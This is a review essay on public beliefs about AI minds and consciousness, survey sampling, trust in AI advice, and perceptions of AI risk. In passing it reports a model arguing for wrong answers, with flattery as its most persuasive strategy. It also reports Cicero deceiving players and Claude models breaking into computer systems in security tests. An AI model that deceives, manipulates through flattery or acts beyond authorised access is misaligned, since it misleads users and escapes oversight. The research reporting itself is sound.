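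Named systems fared worse than AI in general. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 Americans to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things. Each participant saw a random half of the 26, with a picture and a two-sentence description of each. Two questions measured agency, one about making plans and working towards goals and the other about self-control. Two more measured experience, by asking about pain and pleasure. These were some of the average ratings out of 100:

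| | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-rated of all 26 | Rock, 4 | Plate, 4 |
| Lowest-rated AI | Jennie, a robot puppy, 22 | Roomba, a vacuum cleaner, 5 |
| Highest-rated AI | Cicero, a game-playing program, 39 | Jennie, 17 |
| Adult human | 94 | 97 |

Participants rated every AI system higher than a hard drive and lower than an ant on agency. They rated several of the systems about level with a chicken, which they also rated lower than the ant. Their ratings of ChatGPT on experience did not differ reliably from their ratings of a rock.

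The low ratings for experience may be correct. The low ratings for agency are harder to defend, at least if we take the question about plans and goals literally. Cicero plays Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, and participants read that it could negotiate and deceive to compete with the best human players, which an ant can't do. The other agency question, about self-control, may have lowered the average, since participants who think a program is entirely under its makers' control might say it has none. But some people seem to deny that AI has even functional goals, and that is much easier to refute than a denial that it has feelings.

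People did not always assign more responsibility to entities they rated higher in agency. Ladak and colleagues also asked how wrong it would be for each entity to harm someone and how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. Tesla's Full Self-Driving car averaged 55 on these questions, about the same as a chimpanzee and higher than any other AI. Cicero, the AI system rated highest in agency, scored below most of the others on responsibility.

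People can hold one of these denials without the others, but they may still infer one from another. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no capability on the list that a majority of the researchers thought required it. Someone who shares the public's view and is certain that machines feel nothing has reason to expect that they will never do these jobs well, which would be a mistake if the researchers are right.

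It is harder to estimate how many people believe machines have free will. In *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?*, Astobiza (2023) had participants read about John, who sits in an autonomous car without touching the steering wheel, and answer yes or no to whether the car acted freely. In the human version, John touched the wheel, and the question was whether he acted freely. Participants attributed free will more consistently to John than to the car. They also attributed mental states, such as fear and planning, more consistently to a team of human presenters than to Sophia, a humanoid robot.

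Astobiza concludes that the public does not think machines have minds or free will, but only 25 people in Spain took part, which gives a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Weisman and colleagues had several hundred people rate a robot, and these participants largely denied that it had free will, but this was around the beginning of 2016, when few people had talked to a machine that could hold a conversation. The belief that machines lack free will may be very common, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence about feelings.

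### One belief, several totals

News reports have also given the opposite impression, that most people think AI is conscious. They trace back to a survey in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024), in which 300 Americans rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 (clearly none) to 100. A third of them chose 1. The University of Waterloo reported the result in *Is AI conscious?* (2024) under a headline that included "most people say yes", but that majority consisted of everyone who chose 2 or more.

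Suppose the woman with the population quiz thinks there is a 5% chance that ChatGPT is conscious. On this scale she might choose 5, which puts her among the two-thirds who attribute some consciousness to it. Given a choice of yes, no and not sure, she will probably say no, and so be counted as a denier despite holding the same belief. Only someone sure that ChatGPT has no experiences has a reason to choose the lowest number, so the two-thirds are better described as people who would not rule out that it is conscious.

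*Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* put the same question to 1,736 people in Poland, and 74% attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT. Older and more educated participants were slightly more sceptical. The table compares outright denial of consciousness in these two studies with answers to the AIMS question about sentience. It includes the 2024 AIMS wave, reported in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, in which Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) put the question to both a nationally representative sample and people on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants.

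| Study | Who answered | What counts as denial | Share who deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* | 1,736 people in Poland | Lowest rating on a scale from 1 to 100 | 26% |
| Colombatto and Fleming | 300 Americans | Lowest rating on a scale from 1 to 100 | 33% |
| Anthis and colleagues, 2023 wave | 1,169 Americans | "No", when "not sure" was available | 42% |
| Pauketat and colleagues, 2024 wave | 1,099 Americans, representative sample | "No", when "not sure" was available | 45% |
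| Pauketat and colleagues, 2024 wave | 1,510 Americans on Prolific | "No", when "not sure" was available | 64% |

The questions differ in other ways too. Under the AIMS definition, sentience requires feeling good or bad, whereas a machine that only saw red would count as having a conscious experience. That should make denial more common in AIMS. But the AIMS question covers any existing AI, so people can say yes because of a laboratory robot they have vaguely heard of. When asked about ChatGPT alone in the 2023 supplement, only 10% of respondents said it was sentient.

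Definitions can also push answers up or down. Participants in AIMS read that robots and AIs are "intelligent entities built by humans", including virtual copies of human brains and things that may exist only in the future. This definition might well lead people to rate AI higher for analytical thinking, and perhaps for feelings if they pictured a copied brain. Ladak and colleagues' participants rated particular products alongside rocks, ants and people, and may have reserved the upper part of the scale for living things because people were included. This could partly explain why AI scored 36.5 for feelings in AIMS, while no system scored above 17 for pain and pleasure in Ladak and colleagues' study.

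Asking for a probability avoids some of these problems because it lets people say how sure they are. When Dreksler and colleagues asked the public how likely it was that some AI system already had subjective experience, the median answer was 5%, so the median respondent thought it unlikely but possible. The mean was 16%, because a minority gave much higher figures.

Forecasts may also depend on whether people can answer zero or "never". Dreksler and colleagues asked some participants for the chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by certain dates, and the median rose from 30% for 2034 to 60% for 2100. They asked others for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and the median answer was 2050. Dreksler and colleagues think the second group may have given earlier forecasts because it couldn't answer "never", although their statistical comparison of the two versions found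 no reliable difference.

### Whether denial is growing

Between 2021 and 2023, ChatGPT appeared and a Google engineer made headlines by claiming that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. In that time, average ratings in AIMS rose by about four points for analytical thinking and by two to three points for rationality, emotions and feelings. But answers about whether any existing AI is sentient did not change reliably, nor did ratings on an older set of questions about whether computers have minds of their own or AI has intentions.

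The rise did not continue in 2024. That year, 17% of respondents said that sentient AI exists, down from 19% the year before, and 45% denied it, up from 42%. These changes are within the surveys' margins of error. The average of the four ratings was about 46 in 2021 and 49 in 2023. Pauketat and colleagues' index of mind perception, which appears to combine the same four, was 46 in 2024, before any weighting to match the population. They advise caution about trends, and there are only three waves of data. The safest reading is that denial changed little between 2021 and 2024. Opinions may have changed since then, because AI systems have changed a great deal.

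Some people who deny that today's machines can feel do not rule out that future machines could. In the 2024 representative sample, 45% said that no sentient AI exists, but 25% said that it is impossible, while 35% thought it possible and 40% were not sure. At least a fifth of the sample therefore denied that any AI is sentient without ruling out that one could be. Thellman and colleagues' small Swedish study found a similar drop in denial when it asked about robots in principle instead of today's robots. For these people, "machines have no feelings" is a claim about current technology, and they could give it up without changing their idea of what a machine is.

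AI researchers in Dreksler and colleagues' survey thought it less likely than the public did that current AI has subjective experience, but they were more open to the possibility that future AI will. Their median estimate of the chance that some AI already had subjective experience was 1%, compared with the public's 5%. They put the chance that no AI ever would at 10%, compared with the public's 25%. Nobody can check either group's answers against the facts, but the comparison suggests that people who work on AI are less inclined to think machines will never have feelings.

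### Who answers the questions

Ladak and colleagues recruited their participants through Prolific, as do many researchers who study how people see AI. Prolific offers a "representative sample", which Pauketat and colleagues compared with a representative sample from another source. The Prolific sample matched the US population well on age and sex and roughly on ethnicity and region. However, its participants were more likely than those in the other sample to have a university degree (about half, compared with 39%) and to have no religion (36%, compared with 22%). They were also more likely to have had a conversation with a robot or AI (64%, compared with 29%), and fewer reported no experience with one (16%, compared with 48%).

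The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the AIMS questions. Prolific participants said much more often that no existing AI is sentient, as the table shows, and they attributed less mind to AI in general. They also showed less moral concern for AI, averaging 2.5 on a five-point scale compared with 2.9 in the representative sample, and saw AI as less of a threat. They were less likely to support a ban on developing sentient AI, with 57% in favor compared with 66% of the representative sample.

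Knowing the technology better does not seem to explain why Prolific users are more sceptical. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports that people in Colombatto and Fleming's study who used tools like ChatGPT more often were more likely to attribute some consciousness to it. Pauketat and colleagues found a similar relationship between exposure to AI and mind perception. Based on the age, sex, income, politics and AI experience of people in their two samples, they calculated that the Prolific participants should have scored about two points higher on mind perception than the representative sample, but those participants scored five points lower.

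The gap must come from something the survey did not measure, so researchers cannot remove it by giving more weight to the Prolific users who most resemble the general public. The representative sample isn't perfect either, since its members also signed up to answer surveys online. But it is closer to the population on education and income, and it has a much larger share of people with no experience of AI, a group that Prolific mostly misses.

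Relying on Prolific samples is a serious problem when estimating how many people hold a belief. Nearly two-thirds of Prolific participants deny that any AI is sentient, but the better estimate for Americans overall is a little under half. The problem is smaller for experiments, because random assignment makes the groups within a study comparable even when the sample is unrepresentative. The size of an effect may still differ among the public. A story meant to persuade people that AI has no feelings will change few minds on Prolific, where most participants already think so. Pauketat and colleagues warn that a message could also seem more persuasive there than it would be elsewhere.

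The gap between the samples is also a correlation that is weak evidence about causes. Prolific participants denied AI sentience more often and felt less threatened by AI. This is what we would expect if denying sentience made people less afraid, but the samples also differed in education, religion, politics and at least one unidentified factor.

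## Beliefs about machine minds and reliance on AI advice

Psychologists have given conflicting reasons why beliefs about machine minds should affect reliance on AI. People might trust a machine more if they see a mind in it, because a human adviser's competence comes from thinking. Or they might trust it more if they see no mind in it, because a machine without motives has no reason to deceive them. Experiments suggest that perceived agency and perceived experience have different effects, which explains part of the disagreement. However, hardly any of these experiments can show whether the people who trusted an AI more were right to do so.

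### Why seeing a mind might raise or lower trust

Waytz, Heafner and Epley, in *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), argued that people have more confidence in a car that seems thoughtful, just as patients have more confidence in a thoughtful doctor than in a thoughtless one. They tested the idea on 100 people in a driving simulator. Some participants drove an ordinary car. Others had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features from a script. The rest had the same self-driving car, but the researchers named it Iris, referred to it as female and had a recorded human voice deliver much the same script.

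On the second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participant's car. Waytz and colleagues reasoned that people who trusted their car would stay calmer, so they measured heart rates and had raters judge from video how startled each person looked. People in Iris stayed calmer than people in the nameless self-driving car. When the researchers combined these measures with a questionnaire, they found that trust was about half a standard deviation higher in Iris than in the nameless car. Participants also attributed more mind to Iris, and the statistical analysis was consistent with this being why they trusted it more.

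The questions about the car's mind covered how smart it was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. Nearly all of this is perceived agency, so we learn little from the experiment about perceived feelings. The two self-driving cars had the same abilities, so the extra trust in Iris had nothing to do with how well it drove. We can't tell from this whether people trusted Iris too much or the nameless car too little.

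S. Shyam Sundar, who studies media effects at Penn State, has described a seemingly opposite tendency called the machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are more secure and trustworthy than people. Sundar and Jinyoung Kim had 160 people book a flight through a chat agent, either a machine or a human, which then asked for their credit card details. *Machine Heuristic* (2019) reports that people were more willing to give these details to the machine. According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, this preference was much stronger among people who believed in the machine heuristic, and those who did not had no preference.

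Sundar suggests that people trust machines with their data because they think machines don't gossip about it or want to exploit it. This is close to thinking that a chatbot has no motive to lie about Germany. Sundar points out that the people who run the machine may well have such motives. The participants reported only what they intended to do, and some might have hesitated if they had been using a real card.

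People can believe in the machine heuristic without denying that machines have minds. *Machine heuristic* (2024) developed a seven-item scale for the belief and identified six sets of labels that people apply to machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Someone who calls a machine "expert" credits it with something like agency, while someone who calls it "fair" may be thinking of its lack of feelings. The two theories could therefore both be true if people prefer advisers that think well and feel nothing, at least for booking flights and answering factual questions.

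The effect of labelling a source as a machine may also be fading. *Normalizing AI* (Jung, Piercy and Spence, 2026) found that people recognised whether a source was human or AI but did not consistently prefer either. A difference appeared only in a post hoc analysis, among people who scored high on the machine heuristic.

People may discount a machine's advice on emotional matters because they think it lacks feelings. Castelo and colleagues (2019) found that people were about as willing to take financial advice from a computer as from a human, but greatly preferred a human for dating advice. Bigman and Gray (2018) found that people dislike machines making moral decisions, partly because they think machines lack a complete mind. If people think an adviser must be able to feel in order to weigh feelings properly, they will see the fact that a chatbot is only a machine as a reason to trust it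 on facts about Germany and to ignore its advice about a divorce.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency*, the management researchers Vanneste and Puranam argue that perceived agency alone can either raise or lower trust. People regard a more agentic AI as more capable, which raises trust, but they also judge it more on its own character and less on its designer's. A driver whose satnav sends her into a river is likely to feel let down by the company that made it, but if an assistant that seems to make its own decisions does the same, she may feel betrayed by the assistant. People dislike being betrayed, apart from any other harm it does them, so the prospect of betrayal can make them trust an agentic AI less.

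INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* describes the shift from designer to machine this way: "The more animated the puppet, the less noticeable its strings are." Agency here includes intentions and free will, so it is closer to perceived autonomy than to the ability to reason alone. On this view, someone who is sure that a chatbot has no free will may not think of trusting or distrusting it at all, and will ask about the company behind it instead. The theory is hard to refute because it allows trust to rise or fall, but researchers could test it by measuring perceived capability and fear of betrayal separately.

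### Who took the advice

Colombatto and colleagues used a population quiz to test some of these predictions against people's behaviour. In the summer of 2024, 410 adults in the United States each answered 40 questions like the one about Colombia and Germany. They believed the advice came from ChatGPT, but it came from people who had taken the quiz earlier. The researchers matched each participant with one of ten such people, which let them control how accurate the advice was and what it looked like.

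Participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness on a scale from 1 to 100, either before or after the quiz. They also rated its capacity for 20 other mental states, ten related to intelligence, such as memory, planning and reasoning, and ten related to experience, such as fear, guilt and hope. The ratings averaged 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT switched to its answer more often. Colombatto and colleagues call this relationship strong, but while the evidence that it exists is strong, the effect is not very large. Among people who thought ChatGPT had hardly any feelings, those who rated its intelligence 25 points higher (roughly one standard deviation) switched about eight more times per 100 disagreements. The standard deviation in how often people switched was about 36 percentage points, so most of the variation came from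 other factors.

People who attributed more experience to ChatGPT switched somewhat less, though the size of the relationship is less certain. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that an AI with emotions may seem volatile or biased. This fits the machine heuristic, and the result for intelligence fits the theory behind the driving experiment.

The quiz results do not support the common worry that users who think chatbots are conscious will follow them too readily. The correlation between consciousness ratings and switching was −0.10, and a Bayesian analysis found strong evidence against a positive relationship. One possible reason is that people's idea of consciousness includes both thinking and feeling. Those who called ChatGPT more conscious tended to rate it higher on both, and if the two ratings were related to switching in opposite directions, they may have roughly cancelled out.

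These findings are all correlations, and people's habits may explain some of them. Frequent users of companion apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and took less of its advice, while frequent users of assistants such as Siri took more. Companion users may think of AI as something to talk to rather than something to consult about facts. If so, their beliefs about consciousness might not have affected their answers.

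### Whether the advice deserved to be taken

Participants were right 62.7% of the time before they saw the advice, and the advice was right 62.5% of the time. The advice differed from their initial answers on 38.6% of the questions. Participants switched in 58.3% of those cases, and their final answers were right 63.1% of the time, which was not a reliable improvement.

Colombatto and colleagues did not report separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice, but we can estimate both from these averages. Since the advice was about as accurate as the participants, it must have been right in almost exactly half of the disagreements. If people changed their answers only when the advice disagreed with them, they accepted about 60% of right advice and 57% of wrong advice. That would put their sensitivity at about 0.07, barely better than being unable to tell right advice from wrong.

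| What a participant does when the advice disagrees | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never switches | 62.7% |
| Always switches | 62.5% |
| What participants did on average | 63.1% |
| Switches only when the advice is right | About 82% |

Participants could have scored much higher by judging the advice better, but trusting it more or less would have barely changed their scores. A participant who rated ChatGPT's intelligence 25 points higher than another would have switched answers about one more time in the whole quiz. Unless she was also a better judge of advice, that switch was as likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one as the reverse. So the quiz can show that a belief goes with more reliance, but if the belief affects only how readily people switch, the quiz can't show whether it helps them.

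The same belief would affect accuracy more if the adviser were much better or much worse. If a chatbot is right on 95% of such questions and its mistakes are unrelated to people's own, eight extra switches per 100 disagreements would lead to nearly seven more right answers, even if people are no better at choosing when to switch. If the chatbot is right on only 30%, the same eight switches would lead to nearly five fewer.

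Current chatbots know the populations of countries much better than most people do, so the participants who thought ChatGPT intelligent were probably closer to the truth about chatbots than the sceptics were. They were wrong about where the advice came from because the researchers had misled them. It would therefore be unfair to say that they over-trusted ChatGPT.

Colombatto and colleagues also tested whether people responded to the quality of the advice. Participants who happened to receive more accurate advice did not follow reliably more of it (the correlation was 0.06) or think ChatGPT was more intelligent. In Lee and See's terms, their trust lacked resolution. But participants never learned the right answers, so they could judge ChatGPT only against what they already knew, and each saw only about 15 disagreements. If anything, they became slightly more willing to switch answers as they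 went through the 40 questions.

### Saying and doing

People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted it more, but they did not follow its advice more. The correlation with consciousness ratings fell as the measures got closer to the decision itself, from 0.25 for trust in ChatGPT's advice generally to 0.11 for trust in its advice on the quiz and −0.10 for actually taking that advice.

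Participants who said they trusted ChatGPT on the quiz switched more often, with a correlation of 0.58. But a belief can be related to the part of stated trust that is unrelated to behaviour. Someone who thinks of ChatGPT as conscious may feel well disposed towards it and say they trust it in general, without supposing that it knows much about Colombia. A questionnaire that asked only about consciousness and general trust would have made belief in ChatGPT's consciousness look like a cause of over-reliance.

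In the driving simulator, by contrast, people did not report reliably more trust in Iris than in the nameless self-driving car on the questionnaire alone, but their heart rates and startle responses suggested that they were calmer with Iris. Calmness in a crash isn't really reliance either, since by then there is nothing left to decide. Still, the two experiments give little reason to assume that people's reports will always exaggerate the effect of seeing a mind in a machine.

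### Changing the belief or the machine

Researchers have to vary perceived agency to find out whether it causes trust. Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, using two games played for money. In the dictator game, which measures altruism, a player receives some money and decides how much to give a partner, who has no say. In the trust game, the experimenters triple whatever the player sends and the partner decides how much to send back, so a player who expects a fair return should send a lot.

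In one experiment, 730 people played economic games with robots whose pictures ranged from mechanical to almost human. People gave more in the dictator game to robots that looked more capable of feeling (perceived experience), and sent more in the trust game to robots that looked more capable of planning and self-control (perceived agency). Perceived experience accounted for 91% of the variation in the amounts given in the dictator game, and perceived agency for 65% of the variation in the amounts sent in the trust game. But these figures come from averages for only a handful of pictures, which may also have differed in other ways, such as attractiveness.

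Oudah and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, with 150 people, in which they varied the robot's description instead of its picture. They told participants whether the robot could feel pain and whether it could plan actions and exercise self-control. People gave more to robots described as able to feel, and trusted robots more when they were described as able to plan. Each effect held whether or not the robot had the other ability. The robot's picture no longer had a measurable effect once people had a description.

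This is good evidence that perceived agency can cause trust. In Vanneste and Puranam's terms, the advantage of seeming capable must have outweighed any fear of betrayal. But participants may not have seen the robot without agency as an ordinary machine, because a robot that cannot plan or control itself sounds broken.

The games also provide little evidence about whether the extra trust was wise. If a player sends 10 coins, the robot receives 30, and the player profits only if the robot returns more than 10. A robot that plans well might return half the coins or keep them all. Participants who sent more coins to such a robot were guessing its intentions from its abilities.

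In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0. For some participants, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show low, medium or high warmth and competence. For others, they varied its cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). The 115 participants, mostly of student age, each had 18 exchanges with the chatbot and rated it on seven-point scales.

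High competence raised trust by 2.3 points compared with low competence, whereas high warmth raised it by only 0.6. High warmth raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed by 1.3 points, while competence had no reliable effect on them. Cognitive empathy raised trust by about half a point, but affective empathy did not. So people mostly trusted the chatbot for different qualities from those that made it seem human, as the quiz results would suggest.

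Trust seems to have reflected a real difference in answer quality, because a chatbot instructed to be incompetent presumably gave worse answers. But Kadambi and colleagues varied the chatbot's behaviour, not people's beliefs about its mind. They also measured trust by asking people about it, and did not report how often the answers were correct. People might also have given high ratings to a fluent, coherent chatbot whose answers were wrong.

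### Personal and emotional advice

The meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pooled the results of 163 studies, with 82,078 participants, on whether people prefer AI or humans. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when it seemed more capable than humans and the task did not seem to call for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans, by 0.50 standard deviations.

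MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of skin cancer diagnosis, where patients often prefer a human doctor even when an AI system is more accurate, because they feel that medical decisions require an understanding of their own circumstances. This belief about what machines can understand would lead directly to under-reliance, at least if the patient wants the most accurate diagnosis rather than, say, someone to discuss it with.

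It is less clear that people reject AI because a task is emotional. For the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, 13 coders rated how much each of 93 kinds of decision involved emotions. Where AI seemed highly capable, people had no reliable preference between AI and humans, whether or not the decision was emotional. Where AI seemed less capable, they preferred humans by about half a standard deviation in both cases. So the belief that machines have no feelings may make people avoid AI mainly because it leads them to expect poor performance. If the AI performs well, they will rely on it too little.

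Results varied widely around these averages. Even where AI seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary, the supplement's 80% prediction interval for a new study ran from −0.14 to 0.67, so a study could well find a slight preference for humans. The preference for AI was also stronger in attitudes than in behaviour, which is another reason not to infer reliance from what people say. All the studies date from 2000 to 2022, when few people had asked a chatbot for personal advice.

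In another meta-analysis, of 440 results from 76,142 people, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found an average preference against AI of 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that this resistance is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. In Kadambi and colleagues' conversations, for instance, people trusted the chatbot about as much on relationships and healthy living as on biology and history, though it seemed more human to them on the personal topics. But these people were not choosing between a chatbot and a friend, and someone may rate a chatbot's relationship advice quite highly and still prefer to ask a friend.

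Some people turn to AI to talk about their feelings, and a few seem to do so because it is a machine. For *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) collected diaries, chat transcripts and interviews from 24 people who used AI for emotional support at least weekly. Most worried less about privacy and social consequences than when confiding in people, and some described AI as objective and unbiased. This view of AI is an example of the machine heuristic, in an area where people were expected to prefer a human. Others thought of AI as a kind of artificial human.

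Volpato and colleagues found that participants' trust grew as the AI's answers became more personal, and that its warm, personalised language seemed to discourage them from remembering that they were talking to a machine. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly argues that knowing an adviser is a machine may not stop people from responding to it as if it had a human-like mind. So the beliefs about machine minds that people report in a survey may not be the ones that guide them during a difficult conversation. But the 24 participants were already regular users, so the study can't show how common any of this is.

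Researchers usually can't check emotional or moral advice against a correct answer, but they can at least check whether it is consistent. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier work in which AI advice influenced people's moral judgments even though the advice was inconsistent. If a chatbot recommends opposite choices in the same dilemma, people who follow it both times are relying on it badly, whichever choice was right.

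Whether people believe a machine can feel may also affect how they respond to its mistakes. In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, 400 people checked boxes that a simulated warehouse robot picked out. For most of them, the robot chose the wrong box three times in ten, and then apologised, denied the mistake, promised to do better or stayed silent. How much mind people attributed to the robot affected how well apologies and denials restored their trust. The researchers had expected such messages to work better on people who thought the robot could feel. If they do, those people will forgive the robot more readily, even though an apology didn't indicate that it would choose correctly next time.

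People might also rely on an AI differently if they think of it as a teammate rather than a tool. *From Tools to Agents* pools 287 results from over 119,000 people on what leads them to accept AI as a tool or as an agent. But someone can accept an AI as a colleague without knowing when it is wrong.

### When the advice is right and when it is wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied how often a language model gave correct advice. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with the model for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. It argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four discussions, and the researchers then looked at whether participants followed its advice in the fifth.

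Participants who learned the correct answer after each discussion followed a previously helpful model 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, participants followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, which was not a reliable difference. Their reliance tended to start high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. People can adjust their trust to an AI's record quite sharply within four questions if they learn the correct answers. The quiz participants did not get this feedback, which may be why the accuracy of the advice made no difference to them.

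In another experiment, where participants received feedback, they followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. A good record also helped the models more than the human advisers. A lay theory could explain this if people expect a machine that has been right to keep being right but attribute a person's run of correct answers to luck. However, Jones and colleagues did not vary beliefs about minds, and the models may have argued better. Across the conversations, flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success, and people can enjoy flattery without holding any theory of machine minds.

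No published experiment appears to have varied both what people believe about an AI's mind and whether its advice is right, so nobody knows whether such beliefs make people better or worse at telling good advice from bad. An experiment could give people different descriptions of an AI, as Oudah and colleagues did, and then record whether they change their answers when the AI contradicts them, both when it is right and when it is wrong. This would show whether a belief improves their judgment or only makes them more likely to change their answers.

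Colombatto and colleagues have published their anonymised raw data, so a first test may not need a new experiment. Researchers could check whether people's acceptance of right and wrong advice varied with how intelligent they thought ChatGPT was. Each participant faced only seven or eight disagreements with each kind of advice, which would limit the precision. On average, people accepted right advice about three percentage points more often than wrong advice. By a rough calculation, the data could show whether that gap differs by seven points or more between believers in ChatGPT's intelligence and sceptics, but would probably miss anything much smaller.

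## Beliefs about machine minds and estimates of AI risk

In the population quiz, researchers could count how often each participant ended up with the right answer, but they can't do this for estimates of AI risk. We need some idea of how worried people should be about AI before we can ask whether beliefs about machine minds leave them too worried or not worried enough.

### What would count as getting the risk wrong

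The simplest approach is to compare the public's estimates with those of experts. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed thousands of researchers who publish at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40% of them put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. Individual experts are much further apart. The paper mentions Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks it is effectively zero. Whether an estimate of 5% is too low or too high therefore depends on which expert it is compared with.

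Surveys average over such disagreements, but the average depends on who counts as an expert. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 33% of AI practitioners took a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 10% of the public. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, the figures were 56% of experts and 17% of the public. The public was less optimistic in both surveys, but this doesn't show that it overestimates the danger. People who expect AI to go badly may avoid careers in it, and those who do work in it have a financial reason to think well of it. Some researchers suspect the opposite bias in the AI Impacts survey. They told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that it exaggerated the risks because of how it framed its questions and because some of its funders support effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that is very concerned about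 AI.

Forecasts whose dates have passed give a firmer standard. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, also by AI Impacts, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Critics had called this series of surveys alarmist, but Todd reports that AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026, about 28 years before the median forecast,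 and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Many of these errors have a common cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue. It did, so people who had assumed it would not were wrong on several questions at once. Other forecasters expected too much progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that the measurable parts were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

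Almost all of these forecasts are about what AI can do, but people who fear AI worry about what it will do to them. Recorded incidents are more relevant to that worry. In security tests in 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems, so anyone who thought AI agents could not do unauthorised damage was wrong. These incidents don't show how often such damage happens, because companies disclose only what they notice and choose to report.

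A few years without a catastrophe wouldn't prove much either. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10% a year, there would still be about a two-in-three chance of going four years without one. A much longer record would mostly cover systems no longer in use, because AI changes so fast.

### Underestimating capability and underestimating danger

An estimate of AI risk combines the chance that AI becomes able to do serious harm with the chance that it then does so. Suppose Ann and Bob both put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 at 5%. Ann thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will become capable of causing one and, if it does, a 25% chance that it will. Bob's figures are 50% and 10%. If AI then acquires the capability, Ann should raise her estimate to 25% and Bob his to 10%. Researchers who had asked only for the overall estimates could not have detected this difference.

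Beliefs about machine minds can affect either part. Someone who thinks machines can't really reason will probably expect less of their abilities, and Todd's results suggest that such people have expected too little. Someone who thinks machines can't have goals may expect them to become very capable and remain harmless, and the forecasting record provides almost no evidence on whether they will. Capabilities have so far grown without large effects on employment or economic output, as Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected.

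I doubt anyone can now establish whether the public overestimates or underestimates the overall danger of AI. Some of the narrower beliefs behind people's estimates are easier to check, such as the belief that we can always switch off an AI that misbehaves, or that an AI does only what somebody told it to do. Someone who is unworried because of such a false belief is in a sense badly calibrated, whatever the overall probability is.

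### How worried people are

Two American surveys from the early summer of 2023 give very different impressions of how people see AI risk. One, the supplement to the AIMS survey, ran from May to July with 1,099 adults matched to the census. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports its average answers on a seven-point agreement scale, where 4 is neutral. Participants tended to agree that AI may harm future generations (5.1) and people in the United States (4.9), and were closer to neutral about harm to themselves (4.4). The average for the statement that AI is likely to cause human extinction was 3.9.

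In *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, the psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 people in June and concluded that most people disagree with the gloomiest views of AI and are fairly optimistic. The statements that a majority rejected included "I worry that AI is very bad" and "I worry that AI will take over the world" (Hedrih, 2026, *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*).

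Differences in the questions and the participants help reconcile the two sets of answers. Agreeing that AI *may be harmful* to somebody takes much less alarm than worrying that it will take over the world. Guingrich and Graziano also recruited through Prolific, whose users see AI as less of a threat than other Americans do, and some of their participants had just spent at least ten minutes talking to a chatbot. Surveys that ask whether people are more excited or more concerned about AI consistently find more concern, according to *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*.

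Many people are both enthusiastic and worried about AI. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77% of respondents said they felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots and 70% felt worried about the risks. A researcher could describe the same people as optimists or pessimists by reporting only one of these figures.

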